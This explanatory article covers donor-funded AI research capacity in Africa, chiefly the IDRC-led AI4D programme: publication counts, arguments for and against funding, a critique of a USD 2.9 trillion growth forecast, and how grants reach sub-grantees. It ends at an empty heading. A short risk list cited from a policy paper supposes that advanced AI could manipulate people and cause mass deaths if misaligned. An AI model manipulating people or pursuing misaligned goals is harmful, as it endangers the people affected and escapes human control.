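# Building AI research capacity in Africa through international research grant consortia

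## What AI research capacity is and how Africa stands

AI research capacity consists of the trained people, institutions to employ them, data, equipment and steady funding that a country or region needs to choose its own research questions about artificial intelligence and answer them. Most African countries are short of several of these. Since 2020, foreign aid agencies and foundations have pooled money to build these up in African universities, policy institutes and research networks. The largest documented programme is Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D). The International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian public corporation that funds research in developing countries, runs it with Swedish and British aid money. AI4D pays for university laboratories, policy research, datasets and AI applications in fields such as health and agriculture.

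### Capacity and consortia

Individuals, institutions and national systems can each have AI research capacity, and a country may have it at one level without the others. A graduate of the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences, which offers a master's degree in data science, can take her skills abroad, as many do. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (Agbeyangi and Lukose, 2026) describes data scientists and academics leaving for Europe and North America for better facilities, stable funding and higher pay, so that few professors of AI remain. Nobody knows how many such people the continent has. The Social Science Research Council cites estimates from 5,000 to 62,000, a range too wide to come from counting the same thing.

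An institution has research capacity when its research would continue if any one person left. The University of Pretoria, the leading African contributor to research on language technology for African languages, is an example. Many universities are at an earlier stage. *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (Aryee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 156 people in Ghana, Namibia, Rwanda, Kenya and Zambia about AI teaching and resources. Students expected AI to shape their fields, but they averaged only 1.43 for engagement in AI coursework or research and 0.98 for participation in AI activities, on a scale from 0 to 4 where 1 means "occasionally". More than half the answers came from Ghana, so the survey is a poor guide to differences between countries.

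A national system ties institutions together through funding bodies, shared facilities and government policy. South Africa comes closest to having one. iAfrica reports that the country has had a Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research, a network spread over several sites, since 2011. Its National Research Foundation is the funder most often acknowledged in Southern African AI papers. But *The state of artificial intelligence research in South Africa* found a lack of work on how the country's AI research fits with national policy.

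The term "grant consortium" covers two arrangements. Funders may act together, as IDRC and the Swedish aid agency Sida did when they jointly funded the first phase of AI4D. Research institutions may also divide one programme of work among themselves under a single agreement, and South Africa's distributed centre is organised somewhat like this. *Artificial Intelligence for Development*, IDRC's own account of AI4D, describes a looser grouping, a Funders Collaborative in which IDRC, Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), Germany's development ministry and the Gates Foundation coordinate their spending on AI around shared problems.

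Aid agencies use their own terms for these arrangements. Official development assistance (ODA) is government aid that counts towards internationally agreed aid targets. A results framework is the table of indicators and yearly targets that a donor uses to score a programme. A milestone is one of those yearly targets, such as the number of laboratories that should be open by a certain date.

### Africa's share of AI publications

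Sub-Saharan Africa produced 0.83 per cent of the world's AI publications in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The figure covers English-language computer science papers in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, that an automatic classifier labelled as AI. A paper counts once for each country where its authors are affiliated.

The count is hard to turn into a figure for Africa for two reasons. First, the authors' location is unknown for 37.33 per cent of publications. Excluding these would raise the sub-Saharan share to about 1.3 per cent, but that estimate is reliable only if affiliations are missing equally often in every region, which nobody has shown. Second, Stanford HAI uses the World Bank's regions, which group Egypt, Tunisia and Morocco with Saudi Arabia and Iran in a Middle East and North Africa region that has 4.27 per cent of publications. Together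 the two regions have 5.1 per cent, but this includes the Middle East's publications, so the share that the database can place in Africa is lower. Agbeyangi and Lukose put Africa's contribution at "less than 5%", which is compatible with this, but they took the number from two earlier papers and give neither a database nor a year.

*Artificial Intelligence Research in Africa and the Importance of Recall Concept* (Pouris and Thirion, 2025) is the best source on how AI research is distributed within Africa. It reports 45,937 AI publications with at least one African author from 2014 to 2023 in the Web of Science, a commercial index of journals and conferences. Annual output rose from 1,659 to 6,756 over the period. Egypt had 11,920 of the papers, South Africa 7,221, Tunisia 6,987 and Morocco 6,013, together about 70 per cent of the total, with some double counting of joint papers. Northern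 Africa took part in 68 per cent of the papers and Central Africa in barely 1 per cent.

The "recall" in the title of Pouris and Thirion's paper is the share of relevant papers that a search finds. They used more than 387 search terms, 19 AI journals and the index's own AI category. An earlier study by Kondo and Diwani used only a handful of terms, such as "machine learning" and "deep learning", and found 1,644 African papers in a different index over a similar decade, about 28 times fewer than Pouris and Thirion found. A wide search may also include papers that only touch on AI. But a narrow search can easily give a wrong picture of which countries are active, and donors use such studies to decide where to spend.

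A more recent count gives a different ranking. GSMA's *Talent Landscape Mapping & Pathways for the African AI/LLM Language Models Initiative* (2026), which a consultancy prepared for the mobile operators' association, reports over 5,300 African AI publications in 2025. It lists Nigeria, Morocco, Ghana, South Africa and Algeria as the main producers, but not Egypt. Whatever the reason for the difference, the two counts cannot be combined into a single trend. Pouris and Thirion's count is the safer guide to how concentrated African AI research is, because they describe their search in full and a study of a narrower field found a similar pattern. In that study, *The State of Computer Vision Research in Africa* (2024), Northern and Southern Africa together account for about 88.5 per cent of publications.

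### Partners abroad and partners in Africa

African researchers write with foreign colleagues much more than with one another, though the imbalance differs greatly by region. Pouris and Thirion counted joint papers between each pair of African regions and, separately, joint papers with the leading foreign countries. The third column below adds up their counts for the pairs.

| Region | AI papers, 2014–2023 | Joint papers with other African regions | Leading foreign partner |
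|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Africa | 31,228 | 588 | Saudi Arabia (4,773) |
| Southern Africa | 7,482 | 1,027 | United States (850) |
| Western Africa | 4,438 | 835 | China (510) |
| Eastern Africa | 3,740 | 676 | India (880) |
| Central Africa | 542 | 214 | France (116) |

North Africa dominates the continental figures. Its researchers wrote eight times as many papers with Saudi colleagues as with colleagues in the rest of Africa, and papers with the rest of Africa make up at most 2 per cent of its output. The equivalent share is about 14 per cent for Southern Africa and 18 or 19 per cent for Eastern and Western Africa. These are upper limits, because a paper with authors in three regions is counted twice in a region's total. But the table excludes collaborations between countries in the same region, such as Nigeria and Ghana.

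Researchers in sub-Saharan Africa still collaborate more with foreign partners than with other African regions. Southern Africa has 2,796 joint papers with its five leading partner countries and 1,027 with other African regions, though the larger figure counts a paper with both American and English authors twice.

An often-quoted figure of 3.9 per cent for collaboration among Africans covers ten years of publications in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. It appeared in *Towards a Better Understanding of the Computer Vision Research Community in Africa* (2023) and again in the 2024 study of the same field. Because so much of the field's output comes from the north and south of the continent, the figure may reflect North African habits more than those of Kenya or Ghana. It should not be used to represent African AI research in general. An older and broader count, *Machine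 Learning Research Trends in Africa* (2023), classes 1,819 of 2,468 articles over thirty years (74 per cent) as internationally collaborative, but that label alone does not distinguish a Kenyan–Ugandan paper from a Kenyan–British one.

Pouris and Thirion attribute the pattern to money, arguing that researchers go where the resources are, which is almost always abroad. Their lists of the funders acknowledged in papers partly support this. China's National Natural Science Foundation comes first in Northern, Eastern and Western Africa, while neither IDRC nor Sida is among the ten most acknowledged funders in any region. Some of these acknowledgements probably refer to a foreign co-author's grant rather than money that reached an African university. Still, the programmes that describe themselves as building African AI capacity support a small share of the papers that Africans publish.

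It is debatable whether foreign co-authorship is a weakness. The 2023 computer vision study argues for a balance between regional and foreign collaboration. Researchers in neighbouring countries could work together on the problems they share, but partners abroad bring resources the continent lacks, including computing power.

### What African researchers built first

African researchers organised themselves before the large AI grants arrived. Data Science Africa ran summer schools and workshops. The Deep Learning Indaba, an annual conference named after a Zulu word for a gathering, brought together students and researchers from across the continent. Masakhane, an open-source network that builds translation and other language tools for African languages, began in 2018, according to Agbeyangi and Lukose. Working mostly outside well-funded institutions, its members have produced more than 400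 language models and over 20 datasets, in languages including Luganda, Yoruba, isiZulu and Amharic. These totals to date include work done after donors took an interest.

These communities are most visible in the literature on natural language processing, the branch of AI that handles text and speech. In *The Rise of AfricaNLP*, Belay, Hussen and colleagues (2025) searched two decades of papers and identified 1,902 about African languages or African language technology. Output grew slowly from 2005 and then sharply after 2019, which they link to Masakhane and its national counterparts, such as EthioNLP and GhanaNLP. They also credit new models that learn from many languages at once and so can produce useful results from little data. Donor money began to arrive in the same years, and the Lacuna Fund, which IDRC founded with the Rockefeller Foundation and Google.org, is among the main supporters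 the papers acknowledge. The timing alone does not show how much of the growth came from the communities, the models or the grants.

Belay and colleagues found that most of the top contributors of papers about African languages are institutions outside Africa. Pretoria and Stellenbosch lead those on the continent. In Agbeyangi and Lukose's judgement, the communities lacked access to large competitive grants, without which promising prototypes seldom become working applications.

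### From the 2018 white paper to AI4D in Asia

In April 2018, IDRC set out its case for funding AI research in a white paper, *Artificial intelligence and human development* (Smith and Neupane, 2018). Smith and Neupane warned of an "AI divide" between those who can design and deploy AI applications and those who cannot, and expected inequality to grow if nothing changed. Britain's Department for International Development, which later became part of FCDO, paid some of the paper's costs, so British aid contributed to the agenda well before it joined the programme.

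Smith and Neupane recommended much of what AI4D later funded. They called for multidisciplinary centres of excellence that would do research and advise governments, for collaboration between developing countries, for wider access to data and computing, and for AI expertise inside government. They also wanted a survey of AI policies, applications and skills in developing countries, repeated at least every two years.

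AI4D Africa followed in 2020 as a five-year, CAD 20 million partnership between IDRC and Sida. Openaid, Sweden's public aid record, lists the Swedish contribution as closed, with dates of June 2020 to December 2025. IDRC reports that this phase supported three policy research hubs (two working in English and one in French), three laboratories at public universities, and nearly 100 local innovations.

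IDRC also added related projects. AI4D's published timeline lists CAD 8 million in 2021 for AI in the response to COVID-19 in Africa, Asia and Latin America. For 2022, it lists CAD 15 million for AI in global health and CAD 3 million for the Global Index on Responsible AI, which scores countries on their AI governance. "Responsible AI" is the donors' term for AI that is safe, inclusive, respectful of rights and sustainable. The index first came out in 2024, with data from 138 countries.

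The programme's funding grew substantially when Britain joined. At the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, IDRC and FCDO announced a £38 million (CAD 68 million) partnership to consolidate and expand the earlier work. The second phase began in 2024, though IDRC gives its period as 2025 to 2029. In 2024 Britain and Canada also announced £20 million (CAD 35 million) to extend the programme to poorer countries in South and Southeast Asia and the Pacific. These two sums make up the "more than CAD100 million" that IDRC gives for the phase, so about a third of that figure is for Asia and the Pacific rather than Africa.

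## Why funders pay for AI research in Africa, and the case against

Donors give four main reasons for paying African institutions to do AI research: markets and poor states will not pay for enough of it, local researchers know things that outsiders miss, governments need experts of their own, and people who bear the risks of AI should have a say in it. Critics reply that the money would do more good elsewhere, brings little influence over advanced AI, trains people who then emigrate, and lets foreigners choose the research questions.

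### Research as a public good

In economics, a public good is something that many people can use without using it up, and that its producer cannot easily charge for. An open dataset of Hausa speech is close to one. A company that compiles it bears the whole cost while competitors share the benefit, so companies will compile too few such datasets. A poor country's government has little tax revenue to pay for them, and some of the benefit would go to Hausa speakers in neighbouring countries. If the total benefit exceeds the cost, an outside funder has a reason to pay. The AI4D Funders Collaborative draws on this reasoning when it calls skills, data and computing power "digital public goods".

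The label "public good" fits data better than computing power or skills. Two teams cannot use the same processor at the same moment, and graduates take their skills with them when they leave. Private companies also fund AI work in Africa. AI4D's *AI in Africa* (2024), a study by the consultancy Genesis Analytics, lists a Google AI research centre in Accra, a Microsoft research institute in Kenya and a Google plan to invest USD 1 billion in Africa's digital transformation over five years. Companies have good reason to train developers who will use their products, but much less reason to pay for research on how governments should regulate them. The public-good argument is therefore strongest for open data and policy research. It does not show that the work should be done in Africa, however, since a dataset compiled by a laboratory in Toronto would be just as public.

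### Local knowledge

The argument for doing the research in Africa is that an AI application has to suit the diseases, languages and institutions of the place where it is used. African researchers understand these best in the places where they work, so they should lead the research. Smith and Neupane therefore wanted researchers in the Global South (a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) to both direct and carry out the research.

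In one of their examples, a research group at Makerere University in Uganda trained software to detect malaria in blood samples. The software outperformed antibody tests, which often give false positives, and it could help clinics that have no specialist to read microscope slides. FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025), its first annual review of AI4D's second phase, describes a newer project in which a South African team built air-quality sensors for about USD 100 each, installed 30 around Johannesburg and connected them to the national monitoring system.

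These projects show that local teams can build useful things, but showing that they do better than outsiders would require comparing both on similar problems. "Local" is also a broad category, since a professor in Kampala may know little about a village clinic. Smith and Neupane themselves call for stronger links between technology experts and poor communities in the same country.

### Experts for regulators and negotiators

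African governments will have to deal with AI systems that foreign companies build, and they cannot judge these systems without people who understand them. Rules copied from Europe may not suit countries with different institutions and fewer staff to enforce them. On this view, each country needs its own experts, and donors can help train them. Smith and Neupane made this case in 2018 and warned against importing regulation directly.

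In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) report that they knew of no Global South regulator that had investigated the use of AI in its society. They expected little change soon, because expertise and money were scarce and governments had many other priorities.

The same paper gives reasons to doubt that experts would be enough. People can use a virtual private network to reach an AI service that their government has blocked, and the data centres that run it may lie outside the government's jurisdiction. Many countries with data protection laws struggle to apply them. Abungu and colleagues also cite reports that the governments of Uganda and Zimbabwe have used AI surveillance against journalists, politicians and activists. Experts who worked for such a government could make its surveillance more effective, so the argument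 is more convincing for independent regulators, universities and civil society than for governments in general.

Expertise may matter more in international negotiations. Encode Justice (2025), a youth-led advocacy group, argues that agreements that exclude the Global South create gaps that companies can exploit by moving activities to countries with weaker rules. A delegation with its own specialists can spot these gaps in a draft. Whether other countries agree to close them depends more on markets and alliances than on technical skill.

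### A say for those who bear the risks

The argument from fairness is that people are entitled to a say in decisions that put them at serious risk, and that AI developed in a few rich countries and China puts Africans at such risk. People who cannot assess the technology can make little use of a say, so those who want fair decisions should help African countries become able to assess it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports wide agreement that AI will entrench global inequality if its governance leaves out most of the world's perspectives.

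Abungu and colleagues give the fullest account of the risks. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that match or exceed people at economically valuable cognitive tasks, which they expected within five to ten years. They argue that such systems could:

- remove the advantage of cheap labour on which poorer economies rely;
- make armed conflicts more destructive;
- strengthen authoritarian governments;
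- manipulate people on a new scale;
- deepen the dominance of Western cultures;
- cause mass deaths, if developers fail to align the systems' goals with human values.

The evidence for these risks is uneven. Governments already use AI for surveillance, whereas the loss of labour advantage is a projection by economists. Smith and Neupane quoted an estimate that automation put up to 85 per cent of Ethiopian jobs at risk, but warned that there was little evidence for such figures. The probability of mass death from misaligned AI is the hardest to estimate. Abungu and colleagues consider such deaths especially unjust if they occur in the Global South because of technology that mainly benefits the North, a moral point that does not depend on how likely the deaths are.

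Someone can accept all this and still doubt that research grants are the remedy. Even if people have a right to a say, it is a separate question who should pay for it, and a grant to a university laboratory does not ensure that anyone can take part in negotiations. Researchers are also unelected, so their views may differ from those of the people at risk.

### AI4D's theory of change

A theory of change is an aid agency's account of how its spending will lead to results. In FCDO's theory of change for AI4D, grants produce evidence on policy, usable datasets, trained people and new applications. Researchers bring the evidence to governments, which adopt better AI policies, while the most successful applications spread. Together these are supposed to create a responsible AI "ecosystem" that improves people's lives.

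FCDO lists ten assumptions behind this plan. The arguments above depend on several of them: that local leadership makes projects more effective, that the rest of the world wants to hear southern research, and that policies based on local evidence make AI more responsible and inclusive. FCDO also assumes that AI can solve persistent social and economic problems and that good research in this field needs multidisciplinary teams.

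AI4D states its assumptions openly, which is good practice, but its outcome indicators test few of them. The programme counts the countries whose AI governance score improves and the applications that expand, along with the people those applications reach and the extra funding they attract. These indicators don't compare locally led projects with those led by outsiders, so AI4D could meet every outcome target without learning whether local leadership makes the difference it expects. They also don't measure whether a new policy changed how anyone uses AI.

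### The USD 2.9 trillion forecast

To support their case, donors and companies often cite the claim, from the Genesis study for AI4D, that AI could add USD 2.9 trillion to African economies by 2030. Genesis put the worldwide value of AI at USD 16.5 trillion a year, based on reports by the consultancies PwC and McKinsey. Africa has about 2.5 per cent of world GDP, so Genesis assigned it the same share of that value, or about USD 0.41 trillion a year. It then compared African GDP growing at 5.5 per cent a year with a path that also included this yearly gain.

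The study's appendix does not show the final calculation, but USD 0.41 trillion a year for the seven years from 2024 to 2030 comes to about USD 2.9 trillion. If Genesis calculated the figure this way, it is a total for the whole period, though readers can easily mistake it for the amount by which African economies would be larger in 2030.

Two of the assumptions inflate the result. Genesis treated the global figure as a current annual value, but PwC's *Sizing the prize* presented it as a possible future gain of up to USD 15.7 trillion in 2030. WeeTracker's *AI Boom On Track To Supply USD 1 T GDP Boost* (2025) describes USD 1 trillion as nearly a third of Africa's annual output. For Genesis's estimate to hold, AI would have had to deliver a yearly gain equal to about 13 per cent of that output from 2024.

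The other assumption is that AI will raise Africa's output by the same percentage as the world's, about 14 per cent on PwC's figures. But according to BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, PwC forecast 5.6 per cent for Africa, Oceania and some Asian markets together, because it expected them to adopt AI more slowly. The table below shows the recalculated total. In the second row, the gain grows in equal yearly steps until 2030, and the third row also uses PwC's lower percentage.

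| Assumptions | Gain in 2030 (USD trillion) | Total, 2024–2030 (USD trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| Full gain every year, at the world average | 0.41 | 2.89 |
| Gain builds up to 2030, at the world average | 0.41 | 1.65 |
| Gain builds up to 2030, at PwC's 5.6 per cent | 0.17 | 0.66 |

With both changes, less than a quarter of the headline figure remains, and even that depends on a PwC number that was itself an upper estimate. Genesis's forecasts for poverty and jobs have a similar weakness. Genesis calculated that 11 million people a year would leave poverty by assuming 3.5 per cent of extra growth and a 0.74 per cent reduction in poverty for each 1 per cent of growth. With the 3 per cent in Genesis's headline, the same calculation gives about 9 million.

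Later reports repeated the USD 2.9 trillion figure without naming its original source. GSMA's *AI for Africa* (2024) attributed it to "recent estimates", and Google's *Turning AI’s Opportunity into Reality for Africa* then attributed it to GSMA. The figure also returned to AI4D, where Genesis Analytics' *Learning Agenda on the socio-economic and political impacts of AI in Africa* (2025) uses it to introduce a set of research priorities.

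Other estimates are so far apart that they cannot all measure the same thing. Google's *Africa's AI Moment* estimates USD 30 billion for sub-Saharan Africa by 2030, about a hundredth of the Genesis figure. The African Development Bank's *Africa's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Revolution* estimates USD 1 trillion for the continent by 2035. IT-Online, a South African news site, reports on a later PwC study that estimates AI could add up to 4.9 percentage points to African output over a decade. The study's estimates of the global gain range from 1 to 15 points, depending partly on how much people trust the technology.

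Some published estimates of AI's economic benefit to Africa look like errors. Ecofin Agency's *AI Could Add $1.5 Trillion to Africa's GDP by 2030* (2024) reports that the UN Development Programme, citing PwC, expected a gain of USD 1.2 trillion for Africa. PwC gave that figure for Africa, Oceania and the Asian markets combined. The UN Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA) equates a gain of USD 1.5 trillion with 5.6 per cent of African GDP, but Africa's GDP is about USD 3 trillion, and 5.6 per cent of that is only USD 0.17 trillion.

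Even an accurate forecast of this kind would be little help in deciding whether to fund research. The gains come from using AI, and a Kenyan farm advice service would add to them whether it ran on an American model or one built in Nairobi. To justify a grant, a forecast would have to estimate how much African research adds to the gains from imported AI, which Genesis did not attempt. The USD 2.9 trillion figure supports only the claim that AI may matter enough to African economies to deserve study. IDRC has made better use of PwC's work by citing its estimate that only 11 per cent of the gains will go to the Global South, a point that holds if the split is roughly right, even if the total is wrong.

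### Health care and schooling

Even people who think AI research is useful can object that aid budgets are limited and that vaccines or teachers would do more good for the same money. A policy brief for T20 Brasil, a group of think tanks that advised the G20 under Brazil's presidency, says that countries also lose opportunities when they fail to develop their own AI capabilities. This is true, but it does not show whether they lose more by going without those capabilities or without the extra vaccines and teachers.

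Defenders can add that research may produce benefits repeatedly, since a diagnostic tool that works in one clinic can spread to thousands. So far there is little evidence of this from AI4D. In the first year of the programme's second phase, FCDO and IDRC spent about £7.5 million, and its applications reached 1,100 people, all through tools from the first phase. FCDO describes this as mainly a year of setting up projects, so spending per person reached would be an unfair measure of the programme. But defenders cannot yet base the case for funding on the number of people served.

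A proper comparison would estimate how much health or learning each pound buys, but AI4D's outcome indicators measure neither. Better data could resolve that part of the dispute, but funders would still have to make a value judgement about how to weigh a child's treatment today against a country's ability to make its own decisions about AI in ten years.

### Influence over models built elsewhere

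Local research may have little effect on the most advanced models, because foreign companies build them. LaForge (2024), in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, attributes 101 of the 109 most important machine learning models to the United States, Western Europe or China. African donors' programmes cannot close this gap by spending. According to Tech Policy Press, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned to invest roughly USD 320 billion in AI in 2025, more than the combined health spending of all 55 African Union members.

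This objection does not apply to research on malaria tests or air quality, which needs no control over advanced models, but it casts doubt on the hope that African expertise will make those models safer. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) asked whether countries that seem to be bystanders can influence how the world governs catastrophic AI risks. A 2024 paper by Abungu and colleagues proposes that governments appoint expert groups on highly capable AI and form coalitions to press companies and Western states, and that researchers and civil society persuade their counterparts abroad to do the same. These are plausible ways to gain influence, but the paper gives no example of a developer that changed course under such pressure.

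Abungu and colleagues also doubt that fine-tuning by local researchers, which means training an existing model further on local data, would do much to change the Western values built in by the original training. If they are right, African datasets can make models more useful but cannot remove that bias, so any influence on a model's values has to come while companies are developing it. They offer no experiment to support their claim about fine-tuning, although experiments could test it. Either way, local researchers can find faults that foreign developers overlook, such as weaker safeguards in African languages.

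### Trained people who leave

If people trained with donor money emigrate, aid budgets end up subsidising laboratories in rich countries. Genesis, in its study for AI4D, attributes this to a lack of local demand for AI skills. It warns that paying for advanced training without creating local jobs that use it will perpetuate the brain drain, and it recommends apprenticeships, business uses for AI and centres of excellence inside government. On that view, emigration is a reason for donors to change how they spend, not necessarily to stop. How many graduates leave, and how many return or keep working with colleagues at home, are factual questions, but whether an aid programme should count an emigrant's better life as a success is a value judgement.

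### Foreign money and the research agenda

The charge that AI repeats colonial patterns became prominent in 2020. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, Abeba Birhane argued that Western technology companies seek control over African societies through data and infrastructure while presenting this as help, and that their imported products hold back local ones. *Decolonial AI*, by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, extended the criticism to development projects in which outsiders offer technology as the solution to poor countries' problems. Applied to research grants, the argument is that funders choose the questions, so African researchers who depend on foreign money will study what foreigners care about.

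AI4D's structure gives critics some support. The programme's highest body, which approves its plans and budgets and reviews its strategy, consists of one senior official from FCDO and one from IDRC, with no seat for an African institution. The programme is also subject to donor countries' rules. Canada bars its research funders from supporting people with ties to certain listed organisations, though IDRC expects this to matter in the Indo-Pacific and not in Africa. The donors also have their own political aims. When the UK government announced new AI projects in Africa in October 2025, it named stronger "democratic resilience" as a goal alongside development and safety.

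In reply, FCDO cites grantees' reports that there was no major change of direction when Britain joined. This is weak evidence, because the grantees depend on the funder they were speaking to, and continuity shows only that Britain kept to the course IDRC and Sida had set. Grantees do have some influence over how projects run. After one of them raised problems, the programme changed its mentoring model and redesigned a call for scholarships, but neither decision concerned the programme's purpose.

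The donors also pay for criticism of the AI industry. *Digital Sovereignty or Data Colony?*, a policy brief by the consultancy Genesis Analytics for AI4D, warns of "AI colonialism", in which Africa supplies raw data and buys back finished products. It accuses technology companies and the global market. The brief could suggest either that AI4D tolerates radical arguments or that such arguments become safer for donors when they target only companies.

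A more practical defence is that African governments would not replace foreign grants if researchers refused them. Many teams would turn instead to technology companies, whose influence Birhane criticises most sharply. This argument supports accepting the grants but not the way donors govern them, since FCDO and IDRC could give African institutions seats on the committee and keep paying. Comparing African researchers' priorities with the projects that win funding would show how far the money distorts the research agenda. People would still disagree about whether good research can justify giving foreign officials the final decision over work done by Africans.

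## How money passes from donors to research teams

In AI4D's second phase, British and Canadian officials approve the budget, IDRC's staff choose the grantees, and the grantees either do the research or pay smaller teams to do it. Donors call an institution a "hub" if it receives a large grant and passes parts of it, as sub-grants, to teams that it selects and supports. Every organisation along the way sets conditions, keeps some of the money for its own costs and expects reports from whoever it pays.

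### The agreement between Britain and Canada

The second phase has a budget of £63.6 million for the five years to March 2029. FCDO is to pay £53 million and IDRC the other £10.6 million, or about 17 per cent. The split has hardly changed since the donors announced the partnership in November 2023. IDRC's *Combining forces for a new phase of AI for development* gives the Canadian share as CAD 11.2 million out of nearly CAD 70 million, about 16 per cent. AI4D acknowledges additional Swedish money, which FCDO's figures do not list separately.

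AI4D's executive committee, which has one official from each donor, decides how much risk the programme may take. Below it, a management group meets every quarter to review finances and progress, and recommends plans to the committee. IDRC is also the delivery unit, so its staff draft the plans, run the competitions, sign the contracts and supervise the grantees.

IDRC staff write the plans, help to review them and hold one of the two seats that approve them. This means that people who know the grantees take part in the decisions, but it leaves FCDO as the only outside check. Much of what FCDO knows about the grantees comes through IDRC, which designs the monitoring forms and commissioned the evaluation of the first phase.

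In Africa, every project has needed financial approval from both donors. If a laboratory wanted £60,000 of equipment and the donors split the bill in the same proportion as the whole programme, FCDO would pay £50,000 and IDRC £10,000, and both would have to approve the purchase. FCDO calls this a "double burden". For the extension to Asia, each donor instead pays the full cost of certain budget lines, so each item needs only one approval. For example, one donor might pay for all the equipment and the other for all the training.

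FCDO gives no figure for the time this saves. A drawback of the new design is that if one donor withdrew, the lines it paid for would lose all their money at once, whereas the laboratory in the example would still have £10,000 or £50,000 towards its equipment.

### From a call for proposals to a contract

In August 2025, AI4D offered up to four grants of up to CAD 1 million each for research on the social and economic effects of AI in sub-Saharan Africa, with projects lasting up to 36 months. According to IDRC's *Call for concept notes* (2025), Genesis Analytics had spent February to June of that year identifying the most pressing research gaps. The call had four themes: work and livelihoods, productivity, poverty and inequality, and global inequality, including "AI colonialism". Applicants could propose their own questions only within these themes.

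The lead organisation had to come from an eligible country in sub-Saharan Africa. It could bring in up to four others, including partners from outside the region. Universities, think tanks, charities and companies could all apply, but government ministries and UN agencies could not.

Applicants had six weeks to write a concept note of up to 3,900 words. A committee of IDRC staff scored the notes, with 30 per cent of the marks for relevance to the call, 25 for the quality of the research and 15 for the team. Feasibility, the budget and plans for spreading the results counted for 10 per cent each. IDRC preferred projects led by researchers from the Global South and refused to consider any that ignored gender. Only teams short-listed by IDRC staff could submit a full proposal for peer review.

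Winning on technical merit did not yet guarantee a grant. IDRC next checks whether the lead institution can look after the money, a step that donors call due diligence. It asks for:

- audited accounts, or signed unaudited ones if there are no others;
- an organisation chart and the latest annual report;
- manuals for staffing, finance and procurement;
- a list of current donors and what each contributes.

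If IDRC finds weaknesses, it can adjust the payment schedule or require the institution to take on a partner as a condition of the grant. Some host governments also require their approval for the project, and IDRC may drop a project that has not obtained it within six months. Applications led from certain countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Ethiopia, may need further approval within IDRC.

Full proposals were due on 17 November, and the short version of IDRC's *Call for concept notes* gave 1 January 2026 as the expected start, which left about six weeks for peer review, revisions, due diligence, government clearance and signatures. This schedule favours institutions that already hold foreign grants, because they have the accounts and manuals on file, while an institution applying for its first has to produce them quickly.

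IDRC pays grants in instalments, releasing each one when the grantee reaches a milestone set in the contract, according to its *Grants to Institutions* (2021). The milestone is usually a technical or financial report, so a late report delays payment, but it can also be a workshop or a publication. IDRC covers only expenses from the project period and does not pay import duties, which matters to a team that buys its computers abroad. It makes any final payment only after approving both the technical and the financial report, according to its *Managing Funds*. The grantee returns any unspent money to IDRC in Canada.

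Grantees carry the exchange-rate risk as well. Applicants to the 2025 call budgeted in local currency, but IDRC limits its obligations to a fixed sum in Canadian dollars. IDRC's *Grant Monitoring* describes any exchange-rate loss as part of the grantee's "contribution to the project". If the Ghanaian cedi rose by 10 per cent against the Canadian dollar, a laboratory in Ghana would have about 9 per cent less for salaries. If the cedi fell, the grant would cover more in local salaries but no more imported equipment, because the equipment's price in cedis would rise too. IDRC will consider making up a serious shortfall, but only in exceptional cases and towards the end of the project, so the laboratory has to cover it until then.

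### Hubs and sub-grants

In a consortium, IDRC signs a contract only with the lead institution, which makes its own arrangements with the other members. IDRC's *General Terms and Conditions of the Grant Agreement* distinguishes subcontractors from sub-recipients. A subcontractor provides a service for a fee, such as translating a questionnaire. A sub-recipient receives money to pursue part of the project's own aims, for instance by running the survey in a second country. The lead must ensure that its sub-recipients meet the legal requirements of the countries where they work, even if the lead is based elsewhere.

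A regional hub can distribute grants on a larger scale. IDRC issued 34 grants in the first year of the second phase, but FCDO counted 57 AI applications in health alone. IDRC would need many more staff to supervise each of them from Canada. A hub in the region can choose the projects, advise the teams and notice problems sooner.

AI4PEP, a network on preparing for epidemics, works this way. One team it supports, at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology (KNUST) in Ghana, trained a model on 25,344 recordings of mosquito wingbeats to tell species apart, and FCDO reports a success rate of 92 per cent. HASH, a network on reproductive and maternal health, supported a chatbot at the University of Embu in Kenya that gives young people information about HIV in English, Swahili and Sheng, a Nairobi slang. IDRC could not easily run a separate international competition for projects like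 these.

One of the programme's health networks is a global hub that manages four regional hubs. British money for a research team in one of those regions may pass through IDRC, the global hub and the regional hub before it reaches the team.

FCDO has published a breakdown of its money at the first of these steps. In the year to March 2025, 86.0 per cent of the budget went to research and dissemination, and 4.9 per cent went to programme delivery, meaning staff and travel. The remaining 9.1 per cent paid for indirect costs, which are an institution's general running costs, such as its accounts department and buildings. FCDO does not state whose indirect costs these are, but they equal 10 per cent of the other two items combined, which suggests a standard fee for IDRC.

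At most £86 of every £100 from FCDO reaches a hub. The true figure is somewhat lower because the research item also pays for outside consultants. How much the hub keeps is not public, so in the table below the hub and the sub-grantee are each assumed to spend 13 per cent of what they receive on indirect costs. That is the ceiling in a separate African programme, according to the University of Malawi's *SGCI–STISA 2034 Multilateral Research Call*. In the right-hand column, the hub is also assumed to spend a fifth of what remains on selecting, training and supervising teams.

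| Stage | Hub keeps only indirect costs | Hub also pays for support to teams |
|---|---|---|
| FCDO pays | £100.00 | £100.00 |
| Hub receives, at most | £86.00 | £86.00 |
| Sub-grantee receives | £74.82 | £59.86 |
| Left for the sub-grantee's research | £65.09 | £52.07 |

On these assumptions, between half and two-thirds of the money pays directly for the smallest team's research. In the right-hand column, the hub keeps about £26 and the central administration £14, so anyone working out what the system costs needs the hubs' accounts more than IDRC's.

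Whether the £26 is a loss depends on what the grant is for. Donors should keep it small if they want as many chatbots and sensors as possible, but if they want African institutions that can run research programmes, a hub's grant managers and mentors are part of what they are buying. Very low rates for indirect costs also do harm, because a university that cannot recover the full cost of a project has to subsidise the donor from its teaching budget or neglect its accounts.

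### Donors who coordinate their spending

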